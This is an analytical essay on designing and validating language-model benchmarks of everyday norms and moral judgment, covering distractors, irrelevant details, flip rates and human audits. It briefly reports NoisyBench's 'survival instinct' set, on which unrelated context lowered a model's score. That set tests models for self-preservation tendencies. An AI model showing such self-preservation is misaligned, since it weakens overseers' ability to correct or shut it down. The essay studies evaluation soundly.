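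Scoring the two versions as a pair would expose it. *NormViz* (2026) does this for cultural norms, using two images that differ only in the culturally relevant behaviour. A model must correctly classify each image as something to follow, something to avoid or neutral, so a random guesser gets both right one time in nine. For Jordan's two scenes, picking a mug at random would get both right 22% of the time, and picking the odd one out would never get both right.

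Name-matching doesn't help with SNIC's 4,000 "pick it up" requests. Based on the published numbers of objects per scene, picking an object at random would score about 16% if each scene had one right answer. Matching the name in the other 5,000 scenes and picking at random in these 4,000 would score about 26% overall if the named kind of object always appeared three times, and 35% if it always appeared twice. Granite-3 2B, a small model, scored 27.5% when it saw only the scene descriptions. That is well above 16%, but a model could reach it by matching names such as "mug" and guessing when the request doesn't name an object.

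The "pick it up" scenes may contain a different clue. In Jordan's scene, the mugs have an adjective, "clean" or "dirty", while the calculator, pen and notebook have none. If the generator writes the other scenes the same way, a model can ignore every object without an adjective.

Abrams and colleagues say that the larger set introduces "challenging distractors", but the two scenes they print don't support this. The unrelated objects in the handwritten spatula scene all belong in a kitchen, unlike the calculator, pen and notebook in Jordan's scene, which was generated. Both scenes have two wrong objects of the kind the speaker names, so the generated scene has no more competing answers than the handwritten one. Two scenes are too few to judge all 9,000, but the builders could easily count the objects that match each request and report the result.

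### One thing wrong at a time

A harder scene would surround the right mug with near misses. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) does this with 6,000 visual puzzles. Each has one correct solution and four distractors, and each distractor breaks exactly one rule. In a maze, for example, one path goes through a wall, another has a gap, another ends at the wrong exit and another changes level without using a portal. If a model keeps choosing paths that go through walls, the builder knows that the model is failing to check for walls.

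A serving scene could work the same way. The right object is a clean, plain mug that anyone may use. Beside it are a dirty mug, a clean decorative mug, a clean mug that belongs to someone else and a clean bowl. A model that chooses the decorative mug has accounted for cleanliness but not for the norm against serving with decorative items.

Near misses of this kind let a guesser find the answer without reading the request. Four of the five objects are clean, four are plain, four are free to use and four are mugs, and the right object is the one with the most common value of every property. The same shortcut seems to exist in one of Medeiros's tasks, where each distractor changes one property of the correct tile, such as its colour or shape. Medeiros argues that near misses stop models from relying on superficial features, but comparing the options would be enough to solve this task.

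The remedy is to use every combination of the properties. A builder could offer four mugs that anyone may use: clean and plain, clean and decorative, dirty and plain, and dirty and decorative. Each property appears twice, so a guesser can't find the answer by picking the most common properties. The dirty, decorative mug breaks two norms, which makes it a less tempting distractor, but a guesser who goes only by the name "mug" scores just 25%.

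Near misses are also harder to justify as wrong answers for norms than for mazes. A program can confirm that a path crosses a wall, but whether it is wrong to serve a guest's drink in a decorative mug depends on the mug and the household, and many people own decorative mugs for guests to use.

### Borrowed answers

A builder can avoid writing distractors by borrowing the correct answers to other questions, but randomly borrowed answers can be easy to rule out. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) gives the example of a question about the first European country to abolish capital punishment. Random borrowing produced "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", and anyone who knows that the answer must be a country can dismiss all three. A language model instead generated Germany, Italy and Poland.

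Random distractors are good enough for some purposes. Hangya and colleagues wanted to track a model's progress during training without much compute, so they compared multiple-choice scores with free-text scores on the same trivia questions. The average correlation was 0.87 with plausible distractors and 0.86 with random ones. However, their models had at most about seven billion parameters. A strong model would presumably get nearly every question right if the wrong options were as silly as "Ballet", so random distractors couldn't distinguish one strong model from another.

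Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (2025), in *PERCOR*, borrowed more carefully. Their benchmark gives the start of a Persian sentence and four possible endings, and the wrong endings are the true endings of other sentences. To find tempting ones, they represented each text as a list of numbers and scored each candidate by its similarity to the item:

*s* = α cos(*x*, *c*) + β cos(*y*, *c*) + (1 − α − β) cos(*z*, *c*)

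Here *x* is the start of the sentence, *y* its true ending, *z* the two together and *c* the candidate. The function cos measures the similarity between the lists of numbers that represent two texts, and α and β set the weight of each comparison. The method then picks three distractors at random from the 20 highest-scoring candidates.

Because people wrote every ending, the wrong ones don't stand out by their style. But borrowing wrong endings from similar scenes would be risky in a benchmark of norms, because they could also be right. The scene most similar to someone serving tea is probably someone serving coffee, and what is right in one is usually right in the other.

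### Options chosen to fool a model

To choose α and β, Alikhani and colleagues tried 30 pairs of values, had GPT-4o-mini answer the questions each pair produced, and kept the pair that led to the lowest accuracy. This is adversarial selection, in which a builder chooses distractors because they fool a particular model.

Using a model to select distractors makes the benchmark's difficulty depend partly on that model. Suppose models A and B each choose 30% of the available distractors over the right answer, but not the same ones. With one random distractor per item, both score 70%. If the builder keeps only distractors that fool A, then A scores zero, while B still scores 70% if its weaknesses are unrelated to A's. The benchmark makes B look far better even though the models are equally good. If B shares many of A's weaknesses, it will also score poorly, and the builder may mistake a weakness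 of one family of models for a hard problem.

PerCoR's procedure is much milder, because it tunes two numbers for the whole benchmark instead of picking individual distractors that fooled the model. GPT-4o-mini scored 76% on the finished test, higher than the 72% scored by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no role in the selection. Stronger models had little trouble, and OpenAI's o3, released around the same time as the benchmark, scored 92%, compared with 89% for people. The questions that were hardest for GPT-4o-mini were therefore not especially hard for a better model.

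Alikhani and colleagues also replaced the distractors in HellaSwag, an English test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. A language model had written the original distractors. On the harder of the two new versions, scores fell by 14 to 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-27B. Human scores, measured on 200 items from each version, fell from 90% to 83%. Alikhani and colleagues infer that the models had been exploiting the style of the machine-written endings. This is plausible, particularly because Gemma's score also fell even though the new distractors were selected using only GPT-4o-mini. But the lower human scores suggest that some of the new distractors were reasonable endings.

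Adversarial selection tends to collect distractors that are as good as the key, because a capable model can pick them on their merits. Suppose 5% of candidate distractors are as good as the key, and the model picks those half the time and truly wrong ones 10% of the time. About 21% of the distractors it picks are then as good as the key. If a better model picks truly wrong ones only 2% of the time, the figure rises to 57%. So the better the model used for selection, the more of its apparent mistakes are actually errors by the benchmark's builder. The problem would be worse for norms, where far more than 5% of plausible alternatives may be acceptable.

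### What the wrong choices reveal

Builders can check distractors with little effort by recording which wrong option each model picks. An option that no model picks only lowers the score expected from random guessing. For example, if models asked for a mug never hand over the calculator, the builder might as well remove that option.

*EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a pilot study that used this measure on 543 EgoNormia items. Adding an action visible in the video as a fifth option lowered accuracy, and models chose the new option much more often. Adding a random action didn't have this effect. The models evidently tended to choose actions shown in the video, whether or not the person wearing the camera should do them. Before calling these choices errors, a benchmark builder would have to check that the visible action was wrong for that person.

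The next check is whether stronger models avoid the option. If 40% of weak models choose the decorative mug but only 5% of strong ones do, it is probably a good distractor, because the models that choose it also do badly on other items. If 10% of weak models and 60% of strong ones choose the mug that belongs to someone else, the key may be wrong, or the scene may not make the ownership clear. That is a reason to ask people about the item rather than change the key automatically, because strong models can share a mistaken view of a norm. Land and Bikel also compared many models' answers to look for wrong labels.

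Finally, a builder can show models only the options. Balepur and colleagues point out that a model can succeed on such a test in two ways. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and answer that. They count only the first as a shortcut, so they asked models to guess the missing question and checked whether the guess was right. With this check, the share of items counted as having a shortcut fell from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but was still more than a fifth on SocialIQA, which tests social common sense.

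Balepur and colleagues tested ten models and found that removing the items with shortcuts didn't change their ranking, while removing badly written items moved some models by up to two places. This suggests that shortcuts may matter less than unclear questions and implausible distractors when comparing models on general knowledge.

Their distinction is too lenient for norms that depend on the situation. A model may recover the question by inferring from the options that an EgoNormia item is about walking a dog, but it still doesn't know whether the dog is a pet, a stray or a guide dog. Choosing the leash because most dogs are pets is a shortcut, even though the model inferred the question correctly. In SNIC, a builder could test for this by deleting "Jordan is cooking" and keeping the objects and the request. A model that still chose the clean mug as often as before would be getting those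 items right without using Jordan's task.

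## Irrelevant details in the situation

Deleting "Jordan is cooking" removes a fact that should affect the answer. A builder can also run the opposite test and add a fact that shouldn't, such as "It is raining outside." This is an irrelevant detail. A distractor is one of the options, so a model can choose it, but no model can hand over the rain. The detail tests whether the judgment stays the same, since Jordan wants the clean mug in any weather. Such details also restore some of the clutter that, as Snoswell and colleagues complained, dataset authors usually leave out. (Many researchers call these details "distractors" too.)

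### Counting changed verdicts

The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of items on which a model's verdict changes when the builder adds an irrelevant detail.

However, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different verdicts on the same question. Suppose a model picks the clean mug on 90% of runs whether or not it is raining. If the builder runs each version once, the two verdicts will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the rain has no effect. The builder has to run the unchanged question several times to find out how often the verdict changes by chance.

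Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model made small edits to each post, such as removing a sentence, changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence. Four other models then judged who was at fault. The last column of the table is estimated from the second.

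| Model | Verdicts that changed after small edits | Unedited posts where three runs disagreed | Changes expected from randomness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| All four | 7.5% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare 7.5% with 8.3% and conclude that the small edits had largely no effect beyond ordinary variation. But these figures measure different things. The 8.3% counts every post where any of three runs disagreed, while the 7.5% compares one run on the edited post with the most common verdict from the three unedited runs. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts and gives the less common one with probability *q*. Then:

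chance that three runs disagree = 3*q*(1 − *q*)

chance that a new run differs from the majority of three = *q*(1 − *q*)[1 + 4*q*(1 − *q*)]

The second is always between one third and two thirds of the first, which gives the ranges in the last column. By this estimate, only DeepSeek's changes could all be due to randomness, and the edits had a small effect on the other three models. Some of that effect may come from faulty edits, since 6 of the 100 edited posts that two reviewers checked had a minor problem such as a shift in tone.

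A more detailed measure of stability is normalised entropy, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated from 15 runs on each of 200 posts:

NE = −(1/log *K*) Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *K* is the number of possible verdicts (five) and *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. NE is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs are split evenly among all five. If 12 runs blame the writer and 3 blame nobody, NE is 0.31. Across all their edits, including more substantial ones, verdicts were about twice as likely to change at an NE of 0.4 as at 0.05. An irrelevant detail is therefore most likely to change a verdict that was already uncertain.

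The rest of the prompt has to stay fixed during such a test. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put them, changed 22.5% of verdicts on unedited posts, three times as many as the small edits did.

### Smells, noise and human judgment

The best-known experiments with irrelevant details tested people, and they support situationism, the view that minor features of a situation explain much of what people do and that stable character traits explain less than we tend to think. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that pleasant smells, such as that of cinnamon rolls, made people in shopping malls more helpful (Baron, 1997) and that lawnmower noise made people less helpful (Mathews and Canon, 1975).

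Other psychologists tested moral judgments rather than helping. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. In their first study, those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly, so the cause was apparently discomfort rather than disgust.

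Disgust may not affect moral judgment at all. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* cites a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies that found an effect of *d* = 0.11, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations between the group averages. If the judgments follow a bell curve, the typical disgusted person judges more harshly than about 54% of the comparison group. Even this small effect disappeared after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* also says it is unclear whether the effect replicates.

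Some failed replications have their own problems. A 2008 study found that people judged more leniently after thinking about cleanliness, and a later team couldn't reproduce it. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* points out that 41% of the later team's responses were already at "extremely wrong", compared with 28% in the original, so there was less room for the groups to differ. That might explain one failure, but it doesn't answer the meta-analysis. (These doubts concern disgust and cleanliness, not the experiments with smells and lawnmowers.)

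### A story before the question

Shaw and colleagues tested whether language models are sensitive to such details. They took short first-person stories from IDEST, a database in which people had rated each text from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). They removed stories about extreme events such as a death in the family, because grief could excuse someone from their usual duties. They also removed stories that taught a moral lesson or changed mood partway through. They then drew ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative stories from the rest and rewrote them in the second person.

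Shaw and colleagues put a positive, neutral or negative story before a moral question and joined the two with the word "Later". In a positive story, you make breakfast and read the paper. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. In a negative one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a train station. The researchers also chose 30 images, of things like scenery, walls and garbage, but these had much weaker effects than the stories.

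The questions came from three benchmarks. MoralChoice has 687 clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. Shaw and colleagues added 500 everyday actions from Norm Bank (not the NormBank of Ziems and colleagues) and 250 Reddit posts.

For MoralChoice, they read the probability of each answer directly from the model, which avoids the randomness of single runs. They calculated how likely the model was to choose the action that follows a moral rule, *f*, over the action that breaks it, *v*:

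MMAP = *p*(*f*) / [*p*(*f*) + *p*(*v*)]

They averaged this over both orders of the options. The table gives the results for the clear cases.

| Model | No story | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

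The paper's headline result, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama. Its figure fell by 29.7 points with a negative story, or 31% of the starting value. A neutral story lowered it by 20.5 points, so most of the drop came from putting any story before the question, whatever its mood.

The Qwen results are better evidence that mood matters, since the neutral stories did not lower its score and the negative ones lowered it by 12.7 points. But the negative stories may differ from the neutral ones in more than mood. In the train station story, "you" try to become invisible and turn away from the drunk man, so a model that continues the story in character may be less likely to help the next person. Shaw and colleagues used only ten negative stories, and their statistical tests allowed for differences between scenarios but not between stories, so a few unusual stories could account for much of the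 effect.

These averages don't show how often a model's preferred answer flipped. Llama's average could mean that the probability fell to about 67% on every scenario, so its preferred answer never changed, or that its preference reversed on roughly 30% of them. A model can also be stable without being competent. A version of Gemma with 270 million parameters was about as stable as GPT-4.1, staying between 48.6% and 49.7% in all four conditions, but it was guessing.

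On Norm Bank, negative stories raised the average probability that Qwen called an action wrong from 12% to 33%, while neutral stories raised it to 17%. Shaw and colleagues conclude that negative stories make models more disapproving, but the results on the Reddit posts don't fit this well. Shaw and colleagues emphasise a rise in the verdict that everyone is at fault, but that rise was at most about 7 points. The probability that Qwen blamed the writer alone fell from 49% to 12% with negative stories and to 22% with neutral ones, so negative stories made Qwen far more lenient on these posts.

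Shaw and colleagues also told the models to ignore morally irrelevant context. They report that this didn't consistently help and infer that the biases are deeply embedded. That inference seems too strong, because the instruction reduced Qwen's gap between neutral and negative stories from 12.7 points to 2.8. Letting Qwen reason before answering also reduced the gap, from 11.3 points to 1.2 on a set of 50 scenarios.

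The wording of the question may explain part of the effect. The MoralChoice prompt is "Which of the following would you do?", which can be read as a request for a prediction. Qwen sometimes interpreted it this way, reasoning about what someone in a bad mood would be *likely* to do. A person can correctly predict that they will be less helpful after an unpleasant encounter without thinking that they *should* be.

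The results provide little evidence about today's strongest models, because three of the four models were very small and GPT-4.1's answers barely changed on the clear cases. It is also hard to conclude that the models resemble people, as Shaw and colleagues suggest, because they gave none of their items to people and the effect of disgust on people may be close to zero.

### Unrelated documents and misleading stories

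Larger models also lose accuracy when the added text is long or resembles the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built NoisyBench by adding three kinds of text to existing questions: random documents, random chat histories and misleading texts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each question. The added texts were usually over 12,000 tokens long. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the reasoning and alignment sets.

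| Question set | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH-Mini (logical reasoning) | 70.2% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 35.2% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Self-awareness | 97.9% | 85.4% | 76.3% | 92.1% |
| Survival instinct | 84.4% | 79.3% | 53.7% | 82.5% |
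| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 60.5% |

The self-awareness and survival sets test for potentially harmful tendencies in a model's answers. An unrelated chat lowered the survival score by about 31 points, even though a stranger's old conversation gives a model no reason to change its answer.

The results for BBQ are less clear. BBQ tests whether a model fills gaps in a story with stereotypes, so the right answer is often that there isn't enough information to tell. For example, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they got their jobs, and the question is which of them did well in high school. When given an unrelated document first, one model chose the lawyer, which is plainly an error.

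The misleading texts are different because they can be about the people in the question. In one item, Noor and Miguel refuse to sign a school permission slip, and the question is who strictly obeys their husband. The answer key is "Not enough info". With the misleading text added, a model chose Noor, citing a passage in which she listens to a man called Omar, apparently her husband, and accepts his view. Adding this passage could make the key wrong because it gives some evidence, though weak, that Noor is strictly obedient.

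Lee and colleagues used a language model to check that the added texts left the answers unchanged, and removed 2.7% of the samples. The BBQ scores suggest that this check missed some problems. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93.0% to 33.7% with misleading texts. The paper says that a model gets eight attempts at each BBQ question and passes if any of them is right, so a model that guessed among three options would pass 96% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 must therefore have given wrong answers very consistently, which could happen if the texts persuaded it or changed the right answer. Lee and colleagues attribute this fall and Gemini's fall to 60.5% to random material in their discussion, but their table lists both under misleading texts.

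Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because adding a story to an equation doesn't change the answer. So when misleading texts lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME from 76.0% to 41.4%, the drop came from the model's mistakes.

### When irrelevance is in dispute

People often disagree about an ethical case because they disagree about which facts matter. A benchmark builder who labels a fact irrelevant may therefore be taking a side. Unlike the invented worlds of NormWorlds-CF, everyday ethics has no complete list of rules that could settle which facts are relevant.

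A remark can matter even if it adds no new events. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a post in which a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When they replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. His actions were the same, but a reasonable person could think worse of him for his changed attitude. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that some changes in verdict like this may be justified.

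A pleasant smell is the easiest case. Whether you should help the victim of a hit-and-run doesn't depend on whether you have just walked past a bakery, and no major moral theory implies that it does. If mentioning the bakery makes a model stop choosing to help, the model has made an error. But the same smell can be relevant to a different question. If you promised to take the cinnamon rolls out of the oven before leaving, the smell of baking matters because it reminds you to do so.

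Grief is harder to treat as an irrelevant detail, because it is sometimes relevant to blame and perhaps to wrongness. If someone forgets a friend's birthday the week after their mother dies, most people would blame them less, and some would say they did nothing wrong. But grief doesn't excuse leaving an injured person in the road, so a changed verdict about what the person should do in that case would probably be an error. Shaw and colleagues avoided the problem by removing stories about bereavement, but milder events raise it too. For example, someone who has just been grabbed by a stranger has some excuse for ignoring the next stranger who asks for directions.

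Moral theories can disagree about whether the victim's identity matters. If two people are drowning, you can save only one, and one of them is your daughter, most people think you may save her first, and many think you must. A strict utilitarian counts both lives equally and gives the relationship weight only through its consequences. A benchmark builder therefore assumes the utilitarian view by marking a changed verdict as an error, and rejects it by marking an unchanged verdict as an error. Nearly everyone agrees, however, that the victim's race shouldn't matter.

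### What validation would require

Before treating a model's changed verdict as an error, a builder needs to know whether the detail changes people's verdicts and whether people think it should. Separate groups could judge the item with and without the detail, because people who saw both versions might notice the difference and try to be consistent. A third group could say whether the detail should matter. The table shows how to treat a model's changed verdict in each case.

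| Do people's verdicts change? | Do people think the detail should matter? | A model's changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | An error, if it exceeds ordinary variation |
| Yes | No | A bias that people share, and an error by their own standards |
| Yes | Yes | Possibly correct, so the answer key needs revising |
| Either | They disagree | A finding to report, but an error only under a stated theory |

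Showing that an irrelevant detail doesn't change people's verdicts takes more participants than SNIC's nine or ten per scene. If about 90% of people choose the keyed answer both with and without the detail, a builder needs roughly 70 people per version to estimate the difference to within 10 percentage points.

The builder also has to check each detail against the scenario it appears in. Shaw and colleagues reviewed each story for moral relevance, but pairing 30 stories with 1,367 MoralChoice scenarios produces 41,010 combinations. One story, about a roommate who doesn't value cleanliness, may be irrelevant to a hit-and-run but relevant to a quarrel about housework. People can't review every pair, so the builder could have them judge a random sample plus the pairs where the story and the scenario are most alike. Lee and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when the added text resembles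 the question, and the added text is also most likely to be relevant in those pairs.

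## Human checks on the expanded set

After generating items, a builder can also ask people to check whole items. Such a check can answer four separate questions, which the table shows for the scene in which Jordan is cooking and asks for "the mug".

| Question | How to find out | What might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item clear? | Ask people what the speaker is doing and why | Readers can't tell why a cook needs a mug |
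| Is the key right? | Have people choose an object without seeing the key | Most people choose a dirty mug, thinking that Jordan was drinking from it |
| Is every distractor wrong? | Ask which other objects would also do | A dirty mug would do just as well for resting a spoon in |
| How well do people score? | Give the test to people who didn't write or check it | People choose the clean mug only 70% of the time |

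An item can pass some of these checks and fail others. If Jordan is cleaning and the key lists only one of two identical dirty mugs, the request is clear and the keyed mug is a correct answer, but the other mug is too. An overall human score can't replace the checks on single items, because a score of 80% could mean either that everyone misses the same fifth of the items, whose keys are then probably wrong, or that a different fifth of the people miss each item.

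None of the four questions can be answered for SNIC's 9,000 variants from the validation of its seeds. Abrams and colleagues rely instead on their argument about how the variants were constructed, though they add that further validation would be beneficial. At best, that argument supports the answer key. Votes about a spatula in a kitchen can't show that a request in a banquet hall is clear, or that none of the newly added objects would also satisfy it.

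The larger set also has no human baseline. GPT-4.1 got about 60% of it right, but people might score about the same or much higher. The seed study doesn't provide a comparable score, because its participants could tick several objects.

### EgoNormia's two rounds

Rezaei and colleagues had people check the generated items in EgoNormia, a benchmark based on first-person videos. They started with 4,446 samples and finished with 1,853.

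They recruited annotators through Prolific and paid each applicant a dollar to take a screening test. It checked whether people followed instructions, understood the terms and could identify the best action and its justification. Of 350 applicants, 33% passed. Those who went on to the main task did the following for each clip:

1. They watched the clip and chose the best action together with its justification, or wrote their own.
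2. They marked every other action that would be sensible.
3. They watched what the person in the video did next and said whether it matched their choice.

The annotators couldn't change their choice after the last step. This is a good precaution, because they might otherwise take whatever happened next as what should have happened. They could also tick a box if two answers were about equally good, so they were checking clarity and the distractors as well as the key.

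EgoNormia required two annotators to agree on the best action. When annotators wrote a new action, the researchers revised or rejected the item. This first round removed about half of the samples. In the second round, experts reviewed the remaining samples for difficulty and diversity, and 85% passed. These two rates would cut 4,446 samples to about 1,890, which is close to the final number, so the automatic filters that ran beforehand can't have removed many. SNIC's rules may well produce fewer bad items than EgoNormia's language model did, but EgoNormia's results show how many faults automatic filters can miss.

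Rezaei and colleagues report 3,095 annotations from 90 people, but two annotations for each of the 1,853 final items would require 3,706, even without counting the rejected items. Either some items had only one annotator, or someone outside this group, perhaps the researchers themselves, supplied the second judgment.

The check cost only about $1,600 in pay, at $0.40 per annotation plus the screening, or less than a dollar per final item. This excludes the researchers' own time. SNIC's seed study paid participants $1 for six scenes. At that rate, two judgments on each of the 9,000 variants would cost $3,000, and ten would cost $15,000.

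### A human score of 92.4%

People scored 92.4% on EgoNormia, compared with 53.7% for the best model. The human score is the same for the action, the justification and both together, presumably because people chose an action and its justification as a pair, as the annotators did. The models chose them in two steps, so they could get one right and the other wrong. Comparing scores on the action alone is therefore fairer, but the best model's 60.2% is still far below the human score.

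The meaning of the 92.4% depends on who took the test, which Rezaei and colleagues don't explain. Suppose that 95% of people would choose the same action on half of the candidate items, and that people would split 60–40 between two actions on the other half. If the builder keeps only the items on which two annotators agree, about 71% remain. Those two annotators would score 100% on the remaining items. New people would score about 80%, hardly better than the 77.5% they would get on the full set if the answer key were always the more popular action.

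The rule raises new people's scores so little because two annotators often agree by chance. On an item where people split 60–40 between two actions, two annotators agree 52% of the time, and about three in ten of those agreements are on the less popular action. A score of 92.4% from new people would be strong evidence that most of EgoNormia's keys are right, but the same score from annotators on items they had validated would be nearly guaranteed.

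Even a score from new people would cover only the items that were kept, which are situations where two screened Americans agreed. It would not measure how often people agree about everyday situations in general. Applicants also had to identify the best action in a screening test to take part, so people whose sense of politeness differed from the researchers' may have been excluded before they could disagree.

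Rezaei and colleagues also wrote 11 difficult items about videos from a robot's point of view. People got 8 of them right (73%), but with so few items the true rate could be from about 39% to 94%.

### Experts on every item

*MoReBench* used much more human effort per item. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote its scoring criteria, an average of about 430 per expert, and a second expert reviewed the criteria for each scenario (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026). Many of the scenarios came from existing datasets, so most of the effort went into deciding what a good answer should contain.

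In one scenario, students rely too heavily on an AI chess tutor, but giving them less help might hurt their chances in an important tournament. The criteria add or subtract points for things such as recognising the conflict between learning and winning, with weights from −3 to +3, and don't require a particular verdict. This suits dilemmas without a single right answer, which have no answer key to validate or distractors to rule out.

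It also makes the set hard to expand. If a generator removed the tournament from the chess scenario, an expert would have to find and rewrite every criterion that mentioned it. Expert criteria also don't guarantee correct scores, because a language model decides whether each answer meets them. The chosen judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 76%.

### Auditing a random sample

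A builder who can't afford to check everything can check a random sample. If a share *p* of the variants have wrong keys, the chance of finding no wrong keys among *n* sampled variants is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 300 variants, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. So if an audit of 300 finds no errors, the builder can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When an audit of *n* variants finds no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. One wrong key among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. The size of the full set hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so an audit of 300 is about as informative for 90,000 variants as for 9,000.

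The calculation assumes that the audit catches every wrong key in the sample. If reviewers miss half of them, a clean audit only shows that the error rate is below 2%. Reviewers are more likely to miss errors if they see the key before answering, since a plausible answer is easy to accept.

A single reviewer will also raise many false alarms when judging norms. In SNIC's seed study, 16% of responses left out the expected object even in the scenes that Abrams and colleagues kept. If one person judged each of 300 equally good variants, about 48 would look wrong. The builder could then ask ten more people about each of those 48. The 780 total judgments would cost $130 at the seed study's rate, compared with $500 for ten judgments on every sampled variant. This approach is slightly less accurate. If one person in five would choose the wrongly keyed object, the first reviewer will miss a fifth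 of the wrong keys, and the limit after a clean audit rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

### Sampling within each template

An error rate below 1% still allows up to 89 wrong keys among SNIC's 9,000 variants. Rules produce errors in batches, so all 89 could be in one category of 1,000 variants, making up about 9% of it.

For this reason, the builder should sample each template and report its results separately. A sample of 300 spread evenly over SNIC's nine categories gives 33 variants in each. If a rule is wrong throughout its category, the first variant checked will reveal it. If it is wrong for a tenth of the category, 33 variants will include at least one error 97% of the time. But if all 33 are correct, the builder can conclude only that the category's error rate is below about 9%. To show that it is below 1% in every category, the builder would have to check 300 variants in each, or 2,700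 in all, and find no errors.

Sampling by category matters even more when the categories differ in size. A simple random sample of 300 tasks from DeonticBench would include about 256 housing tasks and only 12 immigration appeals, too few to say much about the appeals.

Some faults affect only part of a category. For example, SNIC's cleaning rule might work for every object except towels. If each of the 46 kinds of object is requested equally often, a random sample of 33 variants from the category has a 48% chance of including no request for a towel. Sampling by kind of object as well as by category avoids this. One variant for each kind in each of the nine categories makes 414 variants, 114 more than the original 300, and guarantees that the cleaning sample includes a request for a towel.

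*SurveyReview* (2026), a benchmark for systems that evaluate survey articles, used equal sampling. Two annotators independently labeled 70 units for each of four qualities, including readability and structure. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (related to kappa), was 0.74 overall but only 0.63 for structure. In a purely random sample, agreement on a small category could be that low without much affecting the overall figure.

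### More items or more raters

A builder who is auditing variants or collecting new keys on a fixed budget has to choose between having more items judged and getting more judgments on each item. The right choice depends on how the judgments will be used.

Suppose a builder can pay for 900 judgments, every item has two options, and 85% of people favour the better one. With one rater per item, the builder gets 900 items, but 15% of the keys are wrong. With nine raters per item, there are only 100 items, but fewer than 1% of the majority keys are wrong. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong at random, the measured difference between two models shrinks:

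measured difference = true difference × (1 − 2*e*)

So the 900 items preserve 70% of the difference between the models, and the 100 items preserve 99%. However, random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so it is a third as large with 900 items as with 100. The ratio of the measured difference to the random error is therefore about twice as large for the 900 items, which makes them better for finding out which model is ahead.

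That holds only if the 900 items aren't near copies of one another, and only for comparing models. A model that always gave the better answer would score 85% on them. The builder also couldn't identify the wrong answer keys, because you can't tell from a single vote whether the voter was unusual.

If the key records how people's opinions divide, the builder needs more raters, because with only one, every item looks unanimous. Even with five raters, a 60–40 split will look like 80–20 or 100–0 about a third of the time.

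Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, similarly advise using more items to measure accuracy against the majority, and more raters, often over ten per item, to measure the range of opinion. They base this advice on simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). For each simulated item, the researchers drew a distribution of answers based on real ratings of things such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. The simulated people and model A both answered from that distribution, while model B answered from a version mixed with noise, so a good evaluation should find that A is better. For every dataset, 1,000 judgments in total were enough to show this on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten raters per item.

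The simulations may exaggerate the value of extra human raters. Whenever the researchers increased the number of human answers per item, they also increased the number of answers from each model. Part of the improvement could come from the extra model answers, which cost far less than human ones.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. It compared only one rating with two, so it doesn't contradict the case for ten raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 items, distinguishing two models on one measure took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 judgments. Distinguishing models takes more judgments the closer they are, so a budget of 1,000 may not be enough.

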